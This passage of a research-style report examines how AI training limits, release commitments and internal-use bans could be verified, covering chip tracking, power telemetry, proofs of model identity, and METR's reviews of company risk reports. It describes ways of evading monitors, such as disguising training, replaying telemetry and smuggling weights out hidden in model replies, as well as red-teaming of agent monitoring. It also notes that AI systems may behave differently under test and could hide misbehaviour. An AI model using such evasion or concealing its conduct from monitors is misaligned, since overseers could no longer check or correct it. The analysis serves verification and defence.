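| 10 sites, 100 days | 29,000 | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10 sites, 300 days | 9,600 | 960 | 1 MW |
| 30 sites, 300 days | 9,600 | 320 | 0.3 MW |

Dividing a training run among sites doesn't change the total number of chips, so it hides the run from someone looking for large buildings but not from someone counting chips. Stretching the run over more months makes both kinds of search harder, but it also delays the model and gives the people involved more time to reveal the run.

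The level of the limit matters even more. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A 100-day run would need 290 chips to reach the lowest limit and 290,000 to reach the highest. MIRI's draft treaty sets the lowest limit, and the largest cluster it would leave unregistered, 16 H100s, would need about five years to reach it.

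### Finding undeclared chips

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every one above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

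That is a single test, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the sample was trying to hide. If a state conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Electricity records have similar limits, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power all day.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than buildings. Their report comes from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. Owners would declare how many AI chips they have and where, and would update a register after each sale. Inspectors would monitor the plants that fabricate such chips, of which there are fewer than 20, and follow new chips from there to a declared data centre. Servers around the world could also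 check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from a different chip.

A register of new chips leaves out the millions that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. At the rate in the example above, a million chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. Most of them are probably scattered among ordinary owners, but a cheating state would need only 3 percent for the 100-day run.

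They answer that the problem is largest at the start. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors have to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began.

### Checking declared data centres

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four claims: that a state used its chips as it declared, that those uses obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that the state has no other large cluster. The state has to prove all four, because a cheat will target whichever claim is easiest to fake.

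They describe six layers of verification that could each, in principle, cover all four claims. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and physical sensors. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat who defeated one could still fail at another.

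The table compares the main technical methods and the inspections that support them. The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates unless another source is cited, and they assume that governments want the system to work.

| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | Maturity | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | Who owns the declared chips and where they are | Ownership and locations | Ready, but older chips are hard to trace | Under 1 year; 2 to 4 years for chips that report their location |
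| Inspections and cameras | That the declared chips are there and nobody has altered them | The layout of the site, and the code if inspectors may read it | Ready, with precedents in nuclear arms control | Under 1 year; under 2 for joint control of the gates |
| Power sensors | Roughly how much computing took place, and of what kind | Little about its content | Tests on single chips and small groups | Under 2 years |
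| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Possibly weights and data | Partial taps are feasible; complete ones need redesigned hardware | Possibly several months (Harack and colleagues) |
| Signed records | Which code and data produced a model | Possibly everything, if the encryption fails | Limited versions exist, with doubtful security | 1 to 3 years for add-on processors; 2 to 5 for new chips |
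| Re-running samples | That a declared run really took place | Everything, but only inside a shared data centre | Methods exist, but a state might fake the records | 1 to 5 years |

Inspections are the quickest to set up because inspectors' access can make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read all the code on a cluster can see whether the cluster is training a model without needing special chips. But that code may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site for a time, with limits on their communication with their home country. If doubts remain, the operator can switch the chips off, and inspectors can easily confirm that the chips draw no power.

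Inspectors can use power sensors and network taps to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then subtract the work they have confirmed and check whether enough is left over for a forbidden run. If they can account for 95 percent of the work of 100,000 chips, the remaining 5 percent equals the output of 5,000 chips, which would need 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but less than six days to reach 10²⁴. A margin of error that is tolerable under a high limit is therefore too large under a low one.

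Even when developers are honest, the computation they declare is also hard to match to the computation their chips perform. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may involve 1.5 × 10²⁵, in an example from Scher and Thiergart. A dishonest developer could claim this overhead and use the extra computation for something else. According to Baker and colleagues, narrow margins might also require a separate device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

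The chips would produce the signed records. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key to certify that a particular program and dataset produced a particular model. Confidential computing, which some leading AI chips already offer, would let the other side run agreed tests on the encrypted material and see only the results.

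Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar features, while under a treaty the features would have to withstand a state with physical control of the chips. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also finds existing confidential computing insufficient against the best-resourced adversaries. It tests a cruder method of giving a chip small tasks and using its speed and available memory to infer whether it is busy with something else.

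Harack and colleagues propose a design that does not require trusting the AI chips. Separate network hardware, inspected by both sides, would record cryptographic commitments to all traffic. These are short strings that can later be used to check whether the data have been changed, but do not reveal them. The state being checked would later supply the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Computers there would check whether the data matched the commitments and complied with the rules, and would release only the result. Nobody has yet established how hard or expensive this would be at scale.

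Re-running samples needs a neutral data centre as well. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals along with the data and settings. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training between one saved copy and the next, and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and every false one fails the test, the chance of catching at least one in *n* checks is:

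1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the record is false, inspectors need 29 checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching the fraud. If only a hundredth is false, they need about 300. The main weakness is the assumption that false intervals will fail when re-run, because a state might design data or code that make an invented record appear to work. Re-running also proves only that the declared work took place, so inspectors still need the bookkeeping to rule out other work on the same chips.

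Whistleblower programmes and interviews could expose a secret training run without new equipment. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google listed for an early Gemini model. More staff build and maintain the data centres. A state could still lower the risk of exposure by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a secret run.

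Whether a training limit can be verified today depends on how much secrecy governments insist on. Scher and Thiergart think that determined states could check many agreements very soon by allowing intrusive access. Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified now but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues prefer designs that protect secrets because they assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for work they refuse to expose. A treaty signed in a crisis could start with inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips. A treaty that let governments keep using AI for secret work would need equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced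 in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

### Telling training from ordinary use

A ban on large training runs would be much easier to accept if people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. In inference, data pass through the model in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The weights are then updated. These extra steps change how much power a chip uses from moment to moment.

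*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a monitor can recognise training from measurements that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and trained a classifier to identify which were training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time overall. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier, and tested it on each type of disguise without letting it learn from that type. Accuracy on the hardest types was 43 to 87 percent.

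The classifier also raised a false alarm on about 3 percent of the runs that involved no training. At that rate, inspectors would have to investigate 300 false alarms for every 10,000 such runs. A bigger problem is that the chip's owner controls the software that reads these measurements, and could replay old readings from a permitted task. The method therefore needs tamper-proof reporting, which has the same security problems as signed records.

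Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around a chip's power cables so that they would not have to rely on the chip's own reports. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights. They also tested four ways of disguising training. After learning from other disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the four, and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks specifically for the drop in power raised the result for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

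These are good results for such a cheap measurement, but they come from one H200 chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time. Nobody has shown that the method works on a cluster of thousands of chips against a state that has studied the detector. However, disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, compared with ordinary full training of the same model. With the largest slowdown, the developer of the 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 94,000 chips instead of 29,000 to finish in 100 days, and would be easier to catch by counting chips.

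Scher and Thiergart propose a physical limit that would make large-scale training impractical without anyone having to recognise which workloads are training. Operators would group their chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. One pod is enough to run a large model. A large training run needs many pods, which work on different data and must repeatedly combine their gradients (the corrections to the weights) over the slow connections.

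Their worked example is Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. In conventional training, each pod would exchange about 131 gigabytes of gradients a second. In ordinary use, it only has to receive and send text. From published figures for a group of 16 chips, they estimate the traffic for a whole pod, at 17 bits per token:

(5,000 tokens per second ÷ 16) × 128 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85,000 bytes per second

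Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as ordinary use. Newer methods exchange gradients less often and compress them, and Scher and Thiergart allow for a hundredfold reduction from each. That still leaves 13 megabytes a second, about 150 times what ordinary use needs. A cap of 125 kilobytes a second would allow text generation but slow this kind of training about a hundredfold. Loading the model into a pod would take 75 days under the cap, so operators would need occasional supervised periods of faster traffic. The cap might also make image and video generation impossible. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could introduce such caps within one or two years, mostly with existing technology.

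### Distributed training and post-training

The same savings in traffic help a developer train one model across distant data centres. In the basic method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, often for hundreds of steps, before the sites combine their results. Research up to 2024 showed that this worked well for models with up to about a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Google had also trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, but with very fast connections between them.

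Scher and Thiergart consider a state that divides a training run needing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if this made the run 30 percent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand AI chips, which would make any agreement more intrusive.

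Baker and colleagues reply that chip tracking and whistleblowers still work when the clusters are small. The state still has to obtain the 100,000 chips, and 20 sites need more builders, technicians and suppliers than one. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will work with little loss and design their system to cover small data centres from the start. Neither answer would be enough if developers learned to train frontier models on large numbers of gaming computers, because few governments would accept inspections of private homes.

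Post-training is harder to police because it can start from a model someone else has trained. Twenty-nine chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. They would easily fit in a single container, so finding them would depend almost entirely on knowing where every chip had gone.

Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference, and updates its weights only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their cap on traffic might barely slow a run that spends most of its computing on generating training data. Power monitoring could have a similar problem, since the most successful disguise in both 2026 experiments mixed a little training into a lot of inference. An honest company might produce a similar pattern by accident. To enforce a rule on post-training,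 inspectors would probably need to see the code or signed records of the code.

### Better algorithms

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If the example run needs *C*₀ chips today, then after *t* years the same ability needs:

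*C*₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

The number of chips needed would fall from 29,000 to 9,700 after one year, 1,100 after three and 120 after five. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, so the power needed for such a run would fall almost fivefold a year, from 29 MW to about 1.3 MW in two years. Within the first year, the run would become too small for satellites to detect reliably. The estimate may already be out of date, and progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research.

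One response is to keep lowering the limit, but then inspectors must monitor more and smaller sites, and the limit affects more people who are doing nothing dangerous. Baker and colleagues accept that no compute rule can keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They argue that verification should cover the most advanced models, so that governments learn about new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities become cheap to develop. This approach works better for hacking, where defenders can use the time to repair software, than for a danger that has no known defence. Larger developers also benefit from better algorithms, so a rule on the largest training runs would still cover the most capable models even as older abilities spread.

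Another response is to slow the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses requiring developers to submit the code for training runs on monitored clusters, so that inspectors can check it for forbidden new methods. If a state developed such a method on a small secret cluster and then used it for a large run on monitored chips, the review could expose it. But if the method were efficient enough, the state could do the final run on the secret cluster too, and inspectors would never see the code.

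## Technical studies of checking limits on release and internal use

A release is easier to notice than a training run because somebody outside the company has to receive the model or its answers. The advantage is greatest when the rule is a complete ban on release. Most promises to hold a model back are more complicated and combine several claims, which outsiders have to check in different ways:

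- Nobody has published the weights.
- The general public cannot use the model.
- Only customers on an agreed list can use it.
- The safeguards are working.
- The model that customers use is the one that evaluators tested.
- Nobody inside the company uses the model for a forbidden purpose, such as designing its successor.

### Published weights and public access

When weights appear on a download site, anyone can see the file and run the model to find out what it does. Working out where an anonymous file came from takes longer. The developer can compare the posted weights with its own, but outsiders can't because they don't have the original. A thief could also retrain the copy slightly and post it under another name. Once someone discovers the breach, the site can remove the file, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

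Theft is harder to notice than publication. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with an attacker who controls the servers and smuggles the weights out piece by piece, hidden in ordinary-looking replies. The defence relies on how a language model chooses words. The model gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and the server draws one at random. In a common method, the Gumbel-max trick, the server adds a random number *g* to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest total:

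chosen token = the *i* that maximises log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ

The random numbers used to pick tokens come from a seed, so a separate, trusted server with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. An attacker who chooses tokens to encode a hidden message will often have to pick different ones. Small rounding differences between chips can also change the choice, so the trusted server estimates how likely each token was to come from that seed and flags the implausible ones.

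In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a downloadable model, this left the attacker less than 0.5 percent of the traffic for hidden data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. If a service sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a model of that size would take at least 200 days instead of one:

1,000 GB ÷ (0.005 × 1,000 GB per day) = 200 days

Software bugs set off the same alarm, so an alarm doesn't prove theft. The method also cannot catch an employee who copies the weights onto a drive.

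A company's claim that it has not released a model to the public is the easiest to check, because an inspector can try to buy access to the model. If it is on general sale, the inspector will know within a day. But a company could offer the model under another name or send only some customers' requests to it, and inspectors would then have to recognise it from its outputs.

Inspectors could test whether a company is serving a withheld model in place of an older one by asking the same questions many times. Suppose the old model solves a certain problem in 20 percent of attempts and the withheld one in 60 percent. Fifty attempts would usually be enough to tell them apart. But if the company sent only a tenth of requests to the withheld model, the success rate would rise only to 24 percent, and inspectors would need about 800 attempts to notice reliably. They would also need to have tested the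 withheld model beforehand to know what to look for. If the company chose which accounts received the withheld model, inspectors without one of those accounts would never encounter it.

### Listed customers and working safeguards

Inspectors can test whether a company limits a model to approved customers by applying for access under invented names. If the company refuses all *n* applications, the inspectors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of such applications would succeed, which is about 1 percent after 300 refusals. This result applies only to people who apply in the same way as the inspectors. It does not cover a ransomware gang that uses an approved hospital's stolen password, or an approved customer that resells its access.

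Identity checks have to establish who controls the company that holds an account. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that buy through third countries. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that allowing such indirect purchases leaves a major loophole. To close it, the seller needs ownership records, which a front company will try to falsify. The seller also has usage logs, which may reveal a customer whose requests don't fit its stated business. Outsiders don't have these logs and may learn of a breach only when a customer talks or an attack is traced back to the model.

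Testers can check safeguards by regularly sending requests that the model ought to refuse. Daily tests will reveal a complete filter failure within a day, but a narrow failure can last much longer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in a safeguard classifier (a model that screens for dangerous requests) for eleven months. The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic missed the gap despite having full access to its own system, so outsiders could easily have missed it too unless their tests happened to include the affected requests.

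A dishonest company could also recognise the testers' accounts and apply stricter filters to them. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which it programmed to run more cleanly during emissions tests. Under general release, testers can avoid this by borrowing ordinary customers' accounts, but under restricted release the company knows everyone who has access.

Incident reports provide evidence that testing does not. However, the reporting deadlines in California and New York start when a company learns of an incident, which may be long after the safeguard failed. Once the company knows, it can repair a filter, close accounts or replace the model with an older one.

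### Which model answered

A company might give customers a different version of a model from the one evaluators tested, either to save money or to remove a safeguard that annoyed users. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that lets customers check which model produced a reply without seeing the model's weights.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a mathematical fingerprint of the weights. After answering a request, it can generate a short cryptographic proof that the reply came from those weights. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof. An evaluator could record the fingerprint during testing, and customers could later check the replies they receive against it. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use the method to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema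 que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the main measurements from researchers' tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 can generate proofs for about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Generating proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much work per GPU as running the model normally. FlashProve needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens from this model, compared with 14.3 hours for an earlier system, VerInf.

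A provider that served a trillion tokens a day would still need a huge number of chips to prove every reply:

10¹² ÷ (110 × 86,400) ≈ 105,000 H100s

Checking a random sample of replies takes far less computation than checking all of them. If the provider secretly used a different model for 1 percent of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. If each check covered 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce the 300 proofs in about 47 minutes. The customer or inspector would have to choose the sample after receiving the replies, so that the provider couldn't use the promised model only when it expected a check.

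FlashProve isn't ready for this use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, much less than many real conversations need. It also proves what a special version of the model would do. This version uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token, whereas commercial services normally use a different kind of arithmetic and often choose tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the special version, and none matched its top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail the strict check unless it changed how it ran the model. A looser check gives weaker assurance. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

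Re-running replies on a trusted server, as in the method for detecting theft, should take much less computation than proving them, and it can be done on a random sample. But the trusted server needs a copy of the weights, so an ordinary customer cannot use this method. It suits a developer guarding against intruders, or two states that share a neutral data centre.

Harack and colleagues expect their design for checking training to work for deployment too, on the same five-year schedule. Baker and colleagues likewise treat most of the problem as identifying which models, data and code a state used, after which inspectors can run whatever tests the rule requires. But Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips running for months, and a few customers can use a dangerous model on much less hardware.

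Even a perfect proof shows only that one reply came from a particular set of weights. It doesn't show that the filters around the model were on or that the provider gave nobody else access to a different model. To rule out a second model, inspectors would need to account for everything the provider's chips did, as they would under a training limit.

### The absence of a dangerous ability

Some rules would allow a company to release a model as long as it lacked a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. Compliance with these rules is much harder to verify than with a ban on releasing any model. Buying access to a model is enough to prove that a company broke the ban, but a model that fails every test may still show the ability when a user tries a better prompt, gives it more time or connects it to better tools.

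The formula for refused applications also applies here. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at an attack, testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 1 percent. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 percent and a criminal makes 1,000 attempts:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The criminal would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers could run more attempts, but they cannot cover every target and method. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges a similar limit in testing whether models behave as intended. The company cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on narrower tests and on observations of real use.

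A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what it had expected. Models that did better in tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models. For a rule with a fixed threshold, though, the error in a test result matters more than the ranking, and OpenAI's finding means that regulators cannot assume they know whether tests overstate or understate how well a model behaves in production.

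People may also disagree about what a result means. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors can confirm a model scored below a set limit without knowing whether that limit keeps people safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the available tests without making them safer.

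One example is the disagreement over whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for how far AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. These evaluators could not settle the question even though they had access to far more information than a rival company or foreign government would normally get.

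### Internal use and secret customers

Chip monitoring can do only a limited amount to restrict internal use, because running a model takes so little hardware. The 16 chips in Scher and Thiergart's Llama 3.1 example can generate 432 million tokens a day, roughly the text of 3,000 novels, while drawing about as much power as a few household ovens. A cluster of that size could also go unregistered under MIRI's draft treaty.

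A company doesn't need to hide such a cluster, because it can run the model in a known data centre alongside permitted work, and outsiders will see neither the prompts nor the results. In February 2026 Anthropic had models of the class it calls Mythos, but it didn't make them generally available until June. Anyone who judged compliance by the products on sale could therefore be months behind. Mowshowitz argues that progress can look steady, with one jump, when the trend includes only public models, but appears to have roughly doubled in speed when METR's data on internal models is added.

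Inspectors who found out that a company was using a model would still have to establish why. If a rule banned using the model for AI research, an employee could still ask it to repair the software that runs experiments, and the same repair might help with both safety tests and training a stronger model. Such a rule may affect a large amount of work. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, noted that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks, and Amodei called this ordinary business. A company could obey a ban only by changing the way much of its staff works, and an inspector would need project records, code histories and interviews to check whether it had complied.

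Secret access for a government is harder still to detect. The government can classify the contract and run the model at its own site, where company staff may not know what it is used for. Customer identity checks, the usual safeguard, don't help because the company already knows who the customer is. Harack and colleagues say that one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computing without its cooperation. They also expect checks on AI inside weapons to remain possible only to a limited extent, even after five years of work. A whistleblower or a foreign intelligence agency might expose such an arrangement, but nobody could count on it.

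If a company admits the forbidden use or someone proves it, regulators can cut off the employees or agency involved, but those users keep whatever they have learned.

### What evaluators inside companies have seen

Most outside evidence about internal use comes from evaluators whom companies have let in. METR has published more of it than most evaluators. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the study, which ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026.

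METR also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, and later one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's summaries. An inspector who relied on records from such monitoring to rule out forbidden use could therefore miss a breach, particularly if an AI system learned to hide its misbehaviour.

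Other reviews examined companies' written arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the Claude Opus 4.6 model and drew on an unredacted version of the report, found the evidence mostly clear. Two months later, in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, even though the reviewers had access to private documents.

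The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concerned possible misalignment in the models that Anthropic had by July. It drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or remove any part of its text. It removed nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

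The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this less on safeguards and alignment training than on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will weaken as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

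The November review drew on much more evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates, but METR was allowed to tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions.

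In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and said this was the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. The October review of misalignment came out five days after the announcement but was done under the older, narrower terms.

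Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, and METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish freely. What an outside evaluation proves therefore depends heavily on the evaluator's level of access.

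Mowshowitz welcomes the new access, although he thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept its promise. Besides the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, security is a reason for caution, since each additional organisation with access gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

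Others question whether the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models.

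Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while an AI evaluator has only the access that the company grants and can lose it just when an investigation becomes most important.

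Even so, insiders have uncovered weaknesses that tests of public products could not have revealed. To verify compliance with a ban on a particular internal use, they would also need complete records of model activity, access to the teams doing the work and a legal right to stay. They would probably still be unable to inspect secret government projects.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer can restrict a hosted model without shutting it down by removing a tool such as internet access, lowering the number of requests allowed, or moving all users to an older model. A narrow restriction is often enough if the problem is a stolen account or a faulty filter. If the problem is the model's basic abilities, the developer may have to shut it down for everyone.

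Losing access to a model can be expensive for users who did nothing wrong. Companies write software around a model's behavior, and some evaluate a model for each task before they approve it. Ticong notes that a different version may respond differently from the one a company approved. The company then has to repeat its checks, perhaps while its service is down. Security teams could lose a tool they were using to repair software, while criminals kept using attacks they had already written.

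Customers may also press the developer to restore a withdrawn model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after complaints. That removal was unrelated to danger, but a regulator could face similar pressure after an emergency suspension, and the pressure would grow with the number of customers. Developers could reduce the damage from a suspension by keeping an older, approved model available and requiring important customers to test it as a backup.

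Withdrawal also comes too late if a competitor has already trained its own model on the withdrawn model's answers, and it does not stop anyone from using a secret copy of the weights.

### Release claims compared with a training limit

Inspectors who discover a forbidden 100-day training run after 60 days can stop it before the model is finished or any customer depends on it, but if they take 60 days to discover a forbidden release, users have already had the model for two months. A release is usually much quicker to discover, however, and a well-hidden training run may finish without anyone noticing. The detection delays below are rough estimates based on the methods described above, and a whistleblower could shorten any of them.

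| Claim | What an outsider can observe | Likely detection delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published weights | The file, if someone posts it openly | Hours or days; a quiet theft may never come to light | Remove the file, but copies remain |
| No general access | Whether anyone can buy the model | About a day; weeks or longer under another name | Close access |
| Listed customers only | Results of test applications; customers' reports | Weeks or months, especially after resale or account theft | Close accounts and tighten identity checks |
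| Safeguards working | Replies to test requests | About a day for a complete failure; months for a narrow one | Repair the filter or restrict the model |
| Served model is the tested model | Changes in outputs; cryptographic proofs, if the provider offers them | Possibly hours with proofs; weeks without them | Restore the tested version or test the new one |
| No dangerous ability released | Test results, which cannot prove that an ability is absent | Possibly not until someone misuses it | Restrict or withdraw the model |
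| No forbidden internal use | Almost nothing without access to staff and records | Months, or never | Cut off access, but the results of the work remain |
| No training run above a set size | Chip sales, large data centres and power use; more with inspectors on site | Days or weeks at a well-monitored site; months or never at a hidden one | Stop the run; if it has finished, restrict the model, since nobody can verify deletion |

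## Game theory: when reciprocal release commitments hold

The detection delay also affects a developer's incentive to keep its word. A company has little to gain from cheating if it expects rivals to notice within days, but it may gain a lot if it can hide the breach for most of a year. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a way to estimate the longest delay at which developers would still have reason to honor a reciprocal release commitment.

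### A single decision

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a dangerous hacking model and have promised each other not to release it. The table gives invented monthly profits for each combination of choices, with A's profit first.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 7, 7 | 1, 10 |
| A releases | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If only one developer releases, it wins customers from its rival and earns *T* = 10, while the rival earns *S* = 1. If both release, they split the customers and face the lawsuits and new rules that follow the first attacks, so each earns *P* = 4. If both withhold, each earns *R* = 7 from its older models.

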